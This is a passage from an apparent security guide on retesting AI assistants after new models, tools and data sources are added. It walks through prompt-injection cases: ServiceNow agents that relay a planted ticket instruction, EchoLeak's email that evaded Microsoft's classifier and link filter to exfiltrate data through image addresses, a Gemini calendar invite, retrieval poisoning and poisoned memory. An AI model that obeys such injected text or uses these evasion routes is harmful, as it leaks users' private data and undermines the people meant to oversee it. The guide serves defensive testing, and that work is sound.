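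Neither study measured changes in the tools themselves, because the registry doesn't record tool definitions. *ProbeID* (2026) came closer by sending identical requests to tools on 16 servers over 77 days. The answers from seven tools changed although no server reported a new version number, so an unchanged version number doesn't guarantee unchanged behaviour. Changed answers don't necessarily indicate an attack, since at least one of the seven tools reports current conditions and its answers should change.

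Excessive permissions are a risk even if the developer is honest. Most connectors receive a *token*, a digital key that carries a set of permissions. In OAuth, the usual system for granting them, these permissions are called *scopes*. An email connector may only need to send messages but request a scope that also lets it read and delete mail. If its developer later adds a tool that reads mail, the token already permits it.

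Tokens can also create confused deputies. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* forbids a server to accept tokens issued for a different service, because the services behind it may accept those tokens as if the server had checked them. It also describes a login attack on servers that connect many clients to one outside service under a single identity. Once a user has approved that identity, the user's browser keeps a cookie recording the consent. An attacker can then register a client and send the user a link. If the user opens it, the outside service skips the consent screen because of the cookie, and the attacker receives a code they can exchange for access. The server can prevent this by requiring the user to approve each client separately.

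Ordinary code flaws are the most common problem in Kraishan's results. The scanner found signs of a serious weakness in 11.1% of servers, an estimate Kraishan lowered to about 7.6% after checking a sample of the findings by hand. Most of these servers were too open to the network, often because the developer had turned off authentication or allowed connections from anywhere. Kraishan did not run any of the servers, so the findings don't prove that an attack would work. If the shop's refund server were exposed this way, a thief could call it directly without having to trick the model.

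### What changed in a third of connectors

*Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes*, a study by PromptArmor, which sells connector monitoring, reports that 931 of the 2,517 connectors it tracked from mid-May to the end of June 2026 (37%) changed in some way. Most of the changes it lists were not changes of permission. Based on this figure, news reports in July 2026 claimed that about a third of the connectors for Claude and ChatGPT had changed their permissions within six weeks. One Russian report, *Думаете, что знаете, какие права выдали своему ИИ-агенту?* (Antipov, 2026), makes this claim in its headline and adds that nobody warned the users.

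| Kind of change | Number |
|---|---|
| New tools in existing connectors | 1,686 tools |
| Rewritten tool descriptions | 1,127 descriptions |
| Different inputs accepted | 664 tools |
| Began adding instructions to the model's input | 283 connectors |
| New OAuth scopes | 86 scopes |
| Different network endpoints | 50 connectors |
| Read-only connectors that gained tools able to change data | 21 connectors |
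| Tools reclassified from read-only to able to change data | 12 tools |
| New places to display output, such as interactive panels | 8 connectors |

At most 3.4% of connectors asked for wider OAuth permissions, and that would require each of the 86 new scopes to belong to a different connector. The true share is probably lower, because Slack went from 1 scope to 34, Brex added 16 and Dropbox added 8. Those three connectors would account for 57 of the 86 new scopes if PromptArmor counted them all the same way.

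The headline is wrong about permissions in this narrow sense, but counting scopes understates the risk. An existing token normally keeps the scopes the user approved, so the user can refuse a request for wider ones. The user may not get a chance to refuse a new tool that works within the old scopes. OpenAI had flagged 196 of the new ChatGPT tools as destructive, meaning they can delete or overwrite data. PromptArmor doesn't report how many connectors gained a tool that can change data, so its figures don't show what share became more powerful.

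The sample also makes the 37% hard to interpret. The two directories listed 1,442 connectors in early May and 2,468 at the end of June. The study's total of 2,517 is higher than either, so it must include connectors that joined during the period and probably some that left. A connector that arrived in late June had only a few days to change. PromptArmor doesn't explain how it collected its data or decided that two versions differed, so nobody can easily check the count.

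Some of the changes would matter to a tester even though they add no permissions. The connector for Aleph, for example, began instructing agents to submit feedback whenever one of its tools gave a poor result. The instruction may be well meant, but the feedback goes to an outside company and, as PromptArmor points out, could include sensitive data the user was working with.

PromptArmor suggests using a connector's past changes to judge how likely it is to change again. Bharti's results support this only in part. Servers that had changed their registry description before were almost five times as likely as other servers to change it again. But rechecking only the 5% of servers with the most past changes would catch about 20% of the already known servers whose descriptions changed next. Bharti recommends rechecking a description whenever its text changes. The shop has only a handful of tools,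 so it can store their full definitions at each penetration test and have software compare them with the current ones every day.

### ServiceNow's cooperating agents

A change to one agent can also give another agent more power. ServiceNow sells software for managing support tickets and other internal company work, and its Now Assist product adds AI agents. In November 2025, the security company AppOmni published its researcher Aaron Costello's attack on Now Assist.

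Costello set up two of ServiceNow's standard agents so that only an administrator could use them. One read support tickets and sorted them into categories. The other could read, create and change records. He also created an ordinary user who could file tickets but couldn't read other people's. As that user, he filed a ticket and used its description to instruct any agent that read it to fetch the text of a restricted ticket, with help from other agents if necessary.

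When the administrator used the first agent on this ticket, it called the second, and the restricted text ended up in the ordinary user's own ticket, where that user could read it. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. Both agents ran with the administrator's permissions, because by default Now Assist agents have the rights of whoever starts the interaction. In other tests, Costello got agents to make a user an administrator and to send data out by email. He doesn't report how many attempts this took.

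The attack relied on default settings: the available models supported agent discovery, agents deployed in the same place automatically joined the same team, and each published agent was discoverable. A company could therefore review its ticket-sorting agent, find it harmless, and make it dangerous a month later by publishing another agent that edits records.

ServiceNow told Costello that the agents were working as intended. It updated its documentation and, according to AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World*, emailed customers about the risk. AdExchanger explains that the design is useful because agents with narrow specialities can combine to handle bigger jobs. Customers can restrict the feature. AppOmni recommends having a person approve each use of powerful tools and putting agents with different duties in separate teams.

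Costello told The Hacker News (2025) that this was "expected behavior as defined by certain default configuration options". He objects to those defaults and wants communication between agents to be off unless a company turns it on. It was still on by default in early 2026. He also believes that only human approval would fully solve the problem, and accepts that this would undo some of the automation customers pay for.

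Costello's employer, AppOmni, has a commercial interest, since it launched a product to stop such attacks the same month (AppOmni, 2025). But ServiceNow confirmed the behaviour, so the dispute is only about who should deal with it. ServiceNow has a fair point that blocking cooperation would remove the feature. Its position on the defaults is weaker, because many administrators don't realise that their agents share a team.

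A restricted ticket that reaches the wrong person is a penetration under the definition that Allahbakhsh and colleagues propose, whatever ServiceNow calls it. A customer's penetration tester therefore doesn't need to settle the argument. But ServiceNow won't patch behavior it considers intended, so each customer has to test its own settings.

### Tests for a new tool

Testers can check a tool's permission boundaries without the model by calling the tool directly, with the credentials the assistant would use, and requesting things it should refuse. For the shop's refund tool, these include a refund on a stranger's order, an amount above the limit, a second refund on the same order and a hundred small refunds in a minute. MCP requires servers to validate inputs, control access and limit the rate of calls, so these requests also test compliance with the protocol. Testers should also present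 a token issued for another service, and compare the scopes of the assistant's token with what the tool needs.

MCP servers that need to keep data between calls, such as the contents of a shopping basket, usually give the client a reference called a handle. A tester should try using another customer's handle, since having a handle is not supposed to prove identity. The separation between customers, like other limits enforced outside the model, doesn't need retesting when only the model changes.

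The tester should check more than whether a confirmation dialog appears. If staff must approve every refund, for example, the tester should check whether the screen shows the real order number and amount, and whether the assistant can change them after approval. The tester should also look for ways to bypass the step. If the client skips confirmation for tools labelled read-only, the tester can put that label on a tool that changes data and see whether it runs without confirmation.

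The approval also has to come from a person. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company Manifold Security found a way to forge this approval in Claude for Chrome, a browser assistant. The assistant started certain built-in tasks when the user clicked, but it didn't check whether the click was real, so another browser extension could fake one.

Testers should use the settings that customers and staff will have. PromptArmor notes that Claude's administrators can set each tool to run always, only with approval, or never. One wrong choice could remove the shop's confirmation step. ServiceNow has a property, off by default, that makes an agent run all its tools automatically if any one of them is set to automatic.

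The easiest way to test chains of actions is to start with the harm and work backwards. If the harm is a leaked address, the tester uploads an invoice with hidden instructions to look up an order and email the result. The tester runs the attack repeatedly and records how far the assistant gets each time. If the assistant looks up the order but never sends the email, the shop still learns that the first half of the attack works.

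Error messages can help an attack. The MCP specification recommends that clients pass a tool's error messages back to the model so it can correct mistakes in its request, such as a mistyped date. But if a refund tool rejects an £80 refund with a message that the limit is £50, a hijacked model might split it into refunds of £50 and £30. A tester should provoke such errors and check that the limit applies to the total as well as to each refund.

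Testers should switch on all the tools that people use together. The MCP maintainers describe a demonstration in which researchers combined a malicious calendar event, a calendar server and a tool that runs code. Reading a calendar is fairly harmless until the same agent can also run programs. Embrace The Red's *How Deep Research Agents Can Leak Your Data* makes a similar point about ChatGPT's research agent, which can carry data from one connected source to another.

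Before the shop skips tests of delegation between agents because it has only one agent, it should check whether its new connector uses a second model. PromptArmor reviewed all 487 connectors in Claude's directory for *2 in 5 Claude Connectors Call External AI* and judged that 189 very probably call another AI service. If the shop's email connector uses such a service to draft replies, the second model will read whatever the assistant passes on, and that model's supplier may replace it without telling the shop.

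In a system with several agents, the tester puts an instruction in something the least powerful agent reads and asks for an action that only the most powerful one can take. If the action goes through, the log should show which agent passed on the request and whose permissions the receiving agent used. The company should repeat this test each time it publishes another agent, even if the existing ones haven't changed.

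## Connecting new data

A data connection can expose the model to text written by outsiders, give it access to more private data, or both. A feed of public product reviews has only the first effect, because anyone can write a review but the feed contains no secrets. Connecting a staff folder of sales figures gives the model private data that strangers can't add to. The shop's shared mailbox has both effects, because anyone can email it and it holds years of customers' messages, with home addresses, complaints and photographs of damaged goods.

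The earlier count of 12 attack paths treated the mailbox only as an untrusted source. If the assistant can also search old messages while it talks to a customer, searching the mailbox is a consequential action too, like looking up an order, and the count rises to 3 × 5 = 15. In one of the three extra paths, which needs no hidden text, a customer asks in the chat what other people have complained about, and the assistant searches the mailbox and answers.

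Owners can also misjudge who can write to a source. Tenable's *The Trifecta* (2025) describes flaws in Google's Gemini assistants, since repaired, that allowed injection through search personalisation or logs. A server's log often records part of what each visitor sends, so strangers can write to it, though few people think of logs that way.

### Retrieval, step by step

The assistant can't read the whole mailbox for every question, so the application puts the messages in a retrieval index, as it does with the help articles. A typical design has four steps:

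1. **Indexing.** Software copies each message, splits it into passages and computes an embedding for each passage. It should also record who may read the original.
2. **Permission check.** The application works out which passages the person asking may see.
3. **Search.** It computes an embedding of the question and picks the passages whose embeddings are closest, perhaps the top five.
4. **Insertion.** It adds those passages to the model's input, next to the system prompt and the question.

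The indexing software usually has an account that can read everything, since it has to copy everything. If the developers don't copy the access rules as well, anyone who can ask a question can get at anything in the index. For example, the shop might have a mail folder for complaints about staff that only the manager can open. Without the access rules, the system could use those complaints to answer anyone's question.

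Copied rules can also become outdated. Suppose an employee moves to the warehouse on Monday and loses access to the complaints folder, but the index updates its permissions only on Sundays. The assistant will keep using the folder to answer that employee until Sunday. Similarly, passages from a customer's emails can stay in the index after the emails are deleted from the mailbox. The application can avoid outdated permissions by checking them in the mail system for each question, but this makes every answer slower.

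If customers' messages share one index, every search needs a filter for the signed-in customer, because a single query without it can return another customer's data, such as an address. An instruction in the system prompt is a poor substitute for the filter, since the address would already be in the model's input.

*From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) surveys 120 studies of models that companies rent out. To save money, providers process several customers' requests together and reuse stored work on prompts that begin the same way. The shop can't see this sharing, but it means one customer's requests can affect how quickly another's are answered, and researchers have used such timing to infer other customers' prompts. A leak would do more harm once the shop's prompts contain its customers' emails, so the shop should then ask its provider how it keeps one customer's requests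 separate from another's.

A passage can carry a prompt injection into the model's input at the insertion step. The permission check controls who may read a passage but does not affect whether the model follows any instructions in it.

### Poisoned documents

An attacker *poisons* an index by getting a document into it that the search will select and the model will act on. Both have to happen, so the chance of success for each question is:

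P(success) = P(search selects the document) × P(model obeys it, once selected)

Suppose testers plant an email and ask 40 typical questions, and the search retrieves the email for 12 of them (30%). If the model follows the email's instructions 5% of the times it reads them, the attack succeeds on 0.30 × 0.05 = 1.5% of questions. At 200 questions a day, one email would produce an average of three successful attacks a day. These figures are invented, and a real model might follow the instructions more often on some questions than on others. A large index offers little protection because the search ranks passages by how closely they match the question, so one email among a million can still reach the model if it ranks in the top five.

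Attackers can try to raise the first probability. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, Ravia (2025) explains how researchers at Aim Labs, then the research department of the security company Aim Security, approached this. A single passage's embedding is close to those of only a few questions, so an attacker can cover more questions by sending many emails, or one long email that the software will split into many passages.

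Aim Labs tested whether small alterations could spread copies of the same text across the embedding space. The researchers added random characters and replaced letters with similar-looking symbols, then compared the original and altered texts using an OpenAI embedding model, text-embedding-ada-002. They measured cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and lower as they diverge. It fell as low as 0.7, less than the similarity between the phrases "Greeting card messages" and "Exploring philosophy of science".

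The experiment was small. The 0.7 is the lowest value, and Ravia gives no average. The researchers assumed that a language model could still understand the altered text, which the similarity score can't confirm. They couldn't use the method on Microsoft 365 Copilot, because Microsoft doesn't publish which embedding model Copilot uses. Instead, they wrote a long email with sections on common workplace topics, such as leave and staff onboarding, and repeated their instructions in each section. Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics, but Ravia doesn't report how often.

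An owner therefore has to measure the selection rate on their own index, and again after replacing the embedding model, because a new model changes which passages are closest to a question even if nobody has added a document.

### Memory

Memory works like a retrieval index that the model itself writes. If the assistant saves a note based on a malicious invoice, the application may add that note to the model's input whenever a later question seems related.

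Deleting the invoice doesn't delete the note. The note may also look more trustworthy than the invoice, because the assistant wrote it in its own words and may not have recorded where the information came from. If the application labels uploaded text as untrusted, that label may not carry over to the note.

Microsoft gives a hypothetical example in which the harm comes through advice. A finance chief clicks a "Summarize with AI" button on a blog post, which injects an instruction into an AI assistant. Weeks later, having forgotten the click, the finance chief asks the assistant to research cloud suppliers. It strongly recommends one, and the company commits millions to a contract. A tester who watches only for data leaks and unusual tool calls would record nothing, because neither occurs. The example shows how an injection could last, but it is not evidence of how often this happens.

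### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Copilot answers employees' questions using their mailbox, files, internal sites and Teams chats. People outside the organisation can't use it, but it retrieved incoming email, so an outsider could steal data from it by sending an employee a message.

The untrusted source was an email containing instructions for Copilot. Aim Labs got it past a Microsoft classifier that checked for prompt injection by writing the instructions as though they were for the employee who received it, with no mention of AI. The instructions had no effect until the employee asked Copilot about one of the topics the email covered.

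The private data could be anything in Copilot's input at that moment. Ravia lists the chat history, the documents Copilot had fetched, and preloaded details such as the names of the user and the organisation. The email contained an instruction for the model to pick out the most sensitive item.

Copilot couldn't send email, so the way out was an image. The model placed one in its reply, with the stolen text inside the image's web address. Browsers load images automatically, so the address, and the text in it, would reach the attacker without a click. Microsoft had two barriers against this, and both failed:

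- Copilot removed outside links and images from its replies, but didn't recognise a less common way of writing them.
- The browser loaded images only from an approved list of sites. That list included a Teams service that would fetch any other web address on request, so the attackers could send the data through Teams.

The approved list became dangerous once a model that reads strangers' email could choose the image addresses, though it might have been harmless on a page that only Microsoft's developers wrote.

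Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft repaired it on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install, and published an advisory on 11 June. It is less clear what Microsoft changed, so a customer who wants to test the repair has little information to work from. In *EchoLeak*, a case study based on public information, Reddy and Gujral (2025) mention recent changes that strip such links and images from incoming outside content. They add that the patches "reportedly" let customers restrict Copilot's use of external communications in some contexts.

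Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while its score from the US National Vulnerability Database was 7.5. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a public record of the flaw, shows that Microsoft's score included harm beyond the flawed component and some ability to alter data, while the database's score included neither. According to Ravia, Microsoft confirmed that no customers were affected.

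Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case in which prompt injection caused concrete data theft from an AI system in real use. That overstates it, since researchers carried out the attack and no customer lost data. In a commentary on Ravia's report, Willison describes EchoLeak as an extended version of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Ravia makes a narrower claim that is easier to defend, which is that earlier attacks needed the user to point the assistant at a malicious page or could take only limited data, and this one had neither restriction.

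### The Gemini calendar invitation

In January 2026 the security company Miggo reported a flaw in how Google's Gemini handled calendars. Gemini reads the titles, times, attendees and descriptions of a user's events to answer questions about their schedule, according to Security Boulevard's *Exploiting Google Gemini to Abuse Calendar Invites Illustrates AI Threats* (2026). Anyone who sends an invitation can write its description, so the invitation was an untrusted source.

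According to The Hacker News, the instructions in the description had no effect until the user asked an ordinary question, such as whether they had any meetings on Tuesday. Gemini then summarised the user's meetings for a particular day, including private ones, created a new event with the summary in its description, and gave the user a harmless answer. In many companies' calendar set-ups, the attacker could see the new event and read the summary.

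So the calendar supplied the untrusted text, the private data and the route for sending that data out. An owner who checked only whether the assistant could send messages or load images would have missed that route. The shop should also check whether its mailbox connector can save drafts or add notes, because somebody outside the shop may be able to read them.

SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini* reports that Google confirmed and addressed the flaw, without saying how. This was at least the second repair of the same connection. According to Android Authority, researchers at SafeBreach had earlier used a calendar invitation to hijack Gemini and help control smart-home devices. Google then changed its defences, but Miggo's attack still worked. Miggo sells application security, and the news accounts don't report how many attempts it needed, but Google's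 confirmation shows that the flaw was real.

Miggo's instructions could plausibly have come from the user, and Aim Labs' email read like a note to a colleague. A filter that checks for suspicious wording would find little to flag in either.

Researchers have repeatedly found ways to reach users' email, calendars and files through AI products. OECD's *Google GeminiJack AI Vulnerability Exposes Corporate Data* (2025) records a flaw in two of Google's business products that exposed data from Gmail, Calendar and Docs. Google has patched it. Varonis showed that SearchLeak, a 2026 flaw in Copilot, let an attacker extract a victim's email, calendar entries and files after one click on a link. Microsoft says it has fully mitigated the flaw. The injection arrived in the link, so filtering the mailbox would not have stopped it. Connecting private data to an assistant increases the harm from every injection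 that reaches the assistant, including injections that arrive through another source.

### Whether the user's own permissions are enough

Owners sometimes argue that a new connection adds no risk because the assistant can open only what the user already could. This is largely right about curious insiders. If the application enforces the user's permissions at every retrieval, an employee gains no new access by asking the assistant instead of browsing. They may find things faster, such as a salary file shared with the whole company by mistake, but the company needed to correct that file's permissions anyway.

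Connecting new data can expose it to outsiders even when every user already has permission to read it. The EchoLeak attack depended on an employee's permission to read the stolen documents. Microsoft (2025) says that indirect prompt injection relies on the application having the same access as the user. An employee will usually ignore a stranger's email asking for confidential files, but an AI system connected to the data can follow the request using the employee's access.

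Ravia calls this an *LLM scope violation*, in which untrusted text makes the model use trusted data without the user's explicit consent. This is another case of Hardy's confused deputy, with an email in place of a file name. An owner therefore needs to consider what each text's author could open, as well as what its reader could open.

Microsoft recommends finer permissions. For example, its customers can label sensitive files and stop Copilot from summarising them. Ravia says that, as far as Aim Labs knows, no administrator's setting could have prevented EchoLeak. The two positions are compatible, because a label limits what an attack can reach but does not stop the attack. Reddy and Gujral would go further and have the assistant use only internal sources unless the user asks for outside ones. That would have stopped EchoLeak, but an assistant that ignores outside email is useless for a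 customer-service mailbox. The shop could instead give the assistant access only to the sender's orders while it reads that email.

The argument also rests on a false premise in the shop's case. The shop's customers can't open the shared mailbox, and its order look-up already runs with more access than any customer has. Unless the shop builds the mailbox connection differently, the assistant will be able to open much that its users can't.

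### Tests for a new data source

The safest way to look for leaks is to plant *marker records*, invented records with details that appear nowhere else. A marker might be an email in which a made-up customer complains about order 7741-QX, a purple kettle the shop has never sold. If the kettle appears in an answer to someone who shouldn't have access to the email, the testers have proof of a leak without exposing any real customer's data.

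Each marker should test one boundary:

| Where the testers plant the marker | Who asks about it | What it means if it appears |
|---|---|---|
| The manager's complaints folder | An employee without access | The index has broader permissions than the mailbox |
| A folder an employee has just lost access to | That employee, every hour | Permissions in the index are stale |
| A message the testers then delete | An employee who could read it before | Deletions don't reach the index quickly |
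| One test customer's email | A second test customer | Data crosses between customers |

Before these tests, someone with permission to see the marker should confirm that they can retrieve it. If they cannot, the software may never have indexed the record, so the marker's absence from other people's answers would not show that access is restricted. Testers should look for the marker in tool calls, saved notes and outgoing web requests as well as in replies. They should search for the facts as well as the exact words, since a model may write "a complaint about a kettle" and leave out the order number. They should also search for encoded forms because, as Microsoft notes, attackers can encode data before putting it in a web address.

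To test poisoning, testers email the mailbox from an outside account and then ask real questions from staff and customers. They should record how often the search selects the email and how often the model follows its instructions. They will overstate the selection rate if they ask only about the email's subject, or if the test index is nearly empty, because the planted email then has few competitors. Some emails should read like ordinary business messages, since those got past the defences in both cases above. The shop may have a filter in front of its mailbox, such as the one Microsoft (2026) introduced in July for some business customers, which quarantines email that probably contains an injection. Testers should measure the attack success rate with the filter on, and then put some emails directly into the index to see what would happen if one got through.

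The ways data could leave the system need a separate test. Testers can ask the assistant to produce images and links, in several formats, that point to a server they control, and then check whether the server receives any requests. They should also list every place where the assistant can write and check who can read it. If the shop turns on memory, testers should plant an instruction in one conversation, delete its source, and look for its effects in new conversations over the following days.

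Reddy and Gujral advise testing each new data source before and after release. Some faults appear only in the live system, where the permissions are messier than in a test copy. Planting markers there requires approval and care, so that no employee mistakes one for a real record. The shop can leave a few in place afterwards and set software to alert it whenever one appears in a reply or an outgoing request.

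## Choosing what to test again and running the test

The tests for a new model, a new tool and a new data source overlap, and the shop is making all three changes in one release. If its testers ran every test for every change, they would send the same malicious invoices three times and might run out of time before they reached the mailbox. The shop needs a single plan, with these steps:

1. Record the exact version it wants to release.
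2. Compare that record with the version the testers last attacked.
3. Update the threat model.
4. List the attack paths that are new or altered.
5. Decide how deeply to test each path.
6. Set up a test environment.
7. Test before release and repair what fails.
8. Test again once the live settings are in place.

### The version record

ETSI requires developers and system operators to keep an inventory of their assets, including how these connect, and to have version control for them. The standard leaves the format open. For the shop, one file with six entries is enough:

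| Entry | Last tested version | Proposed release |
|---|---|---|
| Model identifier and settings | Current model | Newer model, plus a smaller one for busy periods |
| System prompt and other fixed text | Version 14 | Version 19 |
| Tool definitions | Open a ticket, look up an order | The same two, send email, issue a refund, search the mailbox |
| Permissions | Read every order | Read every order, refund any order, read the mailbox |
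| Data sources | Help articles, uploaded files | Help articles, uploaded files, shared mailbox |
| Filter settings | Card numbers in chat replies | Unchanged |

Suppose the comparison shows that in April a developer set up a smaller, cheaper model to answer whenever the main one was busy. Customers got faster replies, and nobody mentioned the change or thought of it as a security change. In *RADE*, Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026) argue that an evaluation should cover the whole deployment, including its rules for picking a model, fetching documents or handing over to a person. The shop's record therefore has to name both models and the rule that switches between them.

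The entry for fixed text covers more than the system prompt, because applications often add standing instructions around the customer's message. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) tested small models on 30 tasks that required answering from supplied documents, and checked the content and citations of each answer. Qwen 2.5 passed 26 of the tasks, but adding general-purpose rules to the user's message reduced that to 9. Stricter output instructions helped on a different task. The study didn't involve attacks, but a team that recorded only its system prompt would have no record of the edit that caused the drop.

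Each entry in the record should hold the full text or setting, since nobody can check a live system against a note such as "minor wording changes". Software can then compute a short fingerprint of every entry and compare it with the live system each night. The record also helps when a release goes wrong. ETSI recommends that operators make sure they can restore a known good state, and the last tested version is the obvious choice if the AI company still offers that model.

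### From the comparison to a scope

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends beginning a red-team exercise by asking what the attacker can reach (only the chat, or also tool results and memory) and what they want. The release changed the shop's answers. Before it, attackers were customers and people who could get a file to a customer, and the worst they could do was read orders or submit false tickets. Now anyone with an email address can reach the assistant, and some of them will want money.

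With mailbox search included as an action, the new version has 15 attack paths. Eleven are new, and the other four have changed because a different model now reads the text. The smaller model doubles the number of combinations to 30.

The shop can reduce the number of paths before testing. Removing the email and refund tools from the smaller model leaves it with 3 × 3 = 9 paths and brings the total down to 24. Customers who want refunds at busy times will then have to wait, which will annoy a few of them but is a much smaller problem than testing and defending six extra paths.

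Suppose the shop has ten days of testers' time. The testers should spend most of it on the mailbox and the new tools, for example testing whether a stranger's email can trigger a refund, or make the assistant look up an order and email the result. For false tickets from the chat, an automated rerun of old attacks is enough. The shop needs to repeat each attack more times if it wants to detect rarer successes.

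The plan should also list the paths that the organization decided not to test, along with the reason for each decision and the name of the person who made it. Otherwise, a manager who reads a clean report six months later will assume that the testers covered everything.

### Replays, new attacks and old controls

Testers replay the regression suite, search for new attacks on the new and altered paths, and check that the old controls still work. The plan should set aside time for each task, because otherwise testers tend to do only the replay, which is the easiest to automate.

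Testers build a regression suite from earlier tests. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) describes a cycle in which testers look for attacks, sort the successful ones and turn some of them into repeatable test cases. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends that every new deployment pass the full suite before release. That rule needs a threshold for how often attacks may succeed, because an attack on a language model may work only once in 50 attempts, and a large suite of such attacks would rarely run without at least one success.

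Stored attacks can also stop working for reasons unrelated to security. If the developers rename the ticket tool, an attack that mentions the old name may fail, even though a real attacker would use the new one. Testers should check that each stored attack still reaches the model and refers to things that exist before they treat its failure as a sign of better security.

Searching for new attacks takes the most time, but there is strong evidence that replaying old ones can't replace it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. These included Spotlighting, which marks off the trusted text and tells the model to pay special attention to it, and Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. The fixed attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark succeeded as little as 1% of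 the time against these two defences. The researchers then used a program that has a language model rewrite attacks and keeps the best ones, which raised the success rate above 95% for both.

Testers should try different kinds of attack as well as revising the ones they have. *AutoPI* (2026) points out that a test that omits a technique can overstate a system's robustness, even if the testers adapt their attacks within the techniques they use. For example, a tester could spend a week refining emails that pose as instructions from the shop's manager and not learn whether text hidden in a photograph would work. The test report should therefore list the techniques the testers tried as well as the number of attempts.

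Old controls are usually the quickest to check. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that made more than 20,000 attempts to extract secrets from nine defensive set-ups. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that did not fail was a filter in ordinary application code, which checked each reply before the user saw it and let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks.

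This result favours the shop's card-number filter, which also runs in application code. But the filter checks only chat replies, and the new version can also send text by email. The filter may work as before and still miss a card number in an email. Testers therefore need to repeat the test each old control passed last time and also check that the control covers the new routes.

The shop's plan might look like this:

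| | Replay (1 day) | New attacks (6 days) | Old controls (3 days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer model | All stored attacks, on the old and new models side by side | Uploads that trigger an order look-up | Privacy rule, and the label on ticket text |
| Email and refund tools | Stored upload attacks, with the goal changed to a refund or an email | Look-up followed by email, and false claims about returns | Card-number filter on outgoing email |
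| Shared mailbox | Stored upload attacks, sent as emails | Ordinary-looking emails that ask for a refund | Access rules on staff folders |
| Smaller model | All stored attacks, with the switch forced | Emails that trigger an order look-up | Privacy rule, and removal of the two tools |

The label on ticket text is meant to fix the forged-approval trick, so testing that entry also covers the fix retest the shop needs. The limits on the refund tool are new controls, and testers check them by calling the tool directly before they test attack paths through it.

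The replay should come first because it costs almost nothing, and a bad result can stop the release before the shop has paid for the rest of the test. The controls should come second because if the refund limit doesn't work, developers should fix it before anyone spends days looking for ways around it. Repairs made during the test are changes too, so the testers replay the suite again at the end, on the version the shop will release.

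### When the provider controls the model

The shop rents its model, so it doesn't control the most important entry in its version record. It should ask the AI company for preview access, an exact, or *pinned*, version, and notice of when the old version will be withdrawn.

Customers cannot easily check that a pinned version stays the same. In *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) list what a provider can change while the service looks healthy, including the model's parameters, its compression, the software that runs it and the hardware. They monitored the same model at several providers and found substantial differences in stability.

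In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) looked for such changes on a larger scale. A model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and some providers return the logarithms of the highest ones. The researchers sent the single letter "x" every hour for more than four months to 189 endpoints (the addresses where providers serve models), then looked for sudden shifts in the log probabilities.

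Researchers found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. None were on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, and 34 involved open-weight models, which hosting companies can download and run themselves. The researchers asked some providers about earlier suspected changes. Two didn't reply and two said they couldn't share details, though one of those, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly. The changes remain unconfirmed. On this evidence, a shop that rents an open-weight model from a hosting company has more reason to check for changes than one that uses a pinned OpenAI model.

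Only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned these probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that needs only the model's text. At its least random setting, a model normally begins its answer to a given prompt with the same token every time. For a few prompts, two tokens are almost tied, so the first token varies, and even a tiny change to the model can make it choose the same one every time. The method finds such prompts by trial and error and repeats them on a schedule.

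Over 23 days, this method detected lasting changes at 8 of 53 endpoints. A public changelog confirmed one of these changes. The hosting company Together AI had redirected requests for a Mistral model to a different, larger model. Hourly checks would have cost about 52 US cents a year per endpoint, though the researchers chose cheap endpoints.

Neither method shows the shop what changed or whether the change affects security, and an alarm may only mean that the provider has replaced some hardware. The checks can also miss faults. In 2025, infrastructure faults at Anthropic went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. If requests had reached servers at random, a check of 15 queries would have sent only two or three to the faulty ones on average.

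A lightweight drift check is therefore best used as a trigger. When it raises an alarm, the shop reruns the regression suite, and if those results have changed too, it asks a tester to look for new attacks. The shop should still replay a few stored attacks every night, even without an alarm, because these directly measure whether attacks succeed.

Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, propose a fuller procedure for businesses that rent a model. It has three components:

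- *Production contracts* are measurable rules for how the model must behave.
- A regression suite groups its tests by kind of risk, and the business runs each test several times.
- A *compatibility gate* compares the results for each group with the contracts and holds back the update for review if any group falls short.

In one example, a coding assistant must pass more than 95% of the tests on database code, produce correctly formatted data every time and commit no security violations. Because the gate scores each group separately, an improvement in one can't hide a failure in another.

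Chishti and colleagues tried the idea by hand on seven Claude models, using 25 prompts and three to five runs of each. Code for databases and logins stayed fairly stable between versions, but structured output did not. Opus 4.5, for example, wrapped its results in extra data, which could break a program that expects the old format. One database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. They suggest that the provider had silently changed something, but randomness is at least as likely, because identical prompts also passed in one run and failed in another.

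The trial involved no attacks, and the three researchers acknowledge that they chose their thresholds by intuition. The shop could still use the format for security, with a contract such as "no text in an email may cause a refund to anyone who hasn't returned the goods". A bigger problem is that a gate can hold back an update only if the business controls when the update arrives. If the provider changes the model without notice, the new version is already answering customers when the tests fail, so the gate can only alert the business. The procedure allows for a fallback in such cases, which for the shop could be a switch that turns off the refund tool within minutes.

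### The test environment and the live system

Most of the test should run on a separate copy of the assistant, with invented customers, orders and emails. The copy's permissions should match the live assistant's exactly. If the live look-up account can read every real order, the test account should be able to read every invented one, so that testers can find out what a hijacked assistant could do with that access. Developers often give test copies either full administrator rights or almost none, and both make the results misleading.

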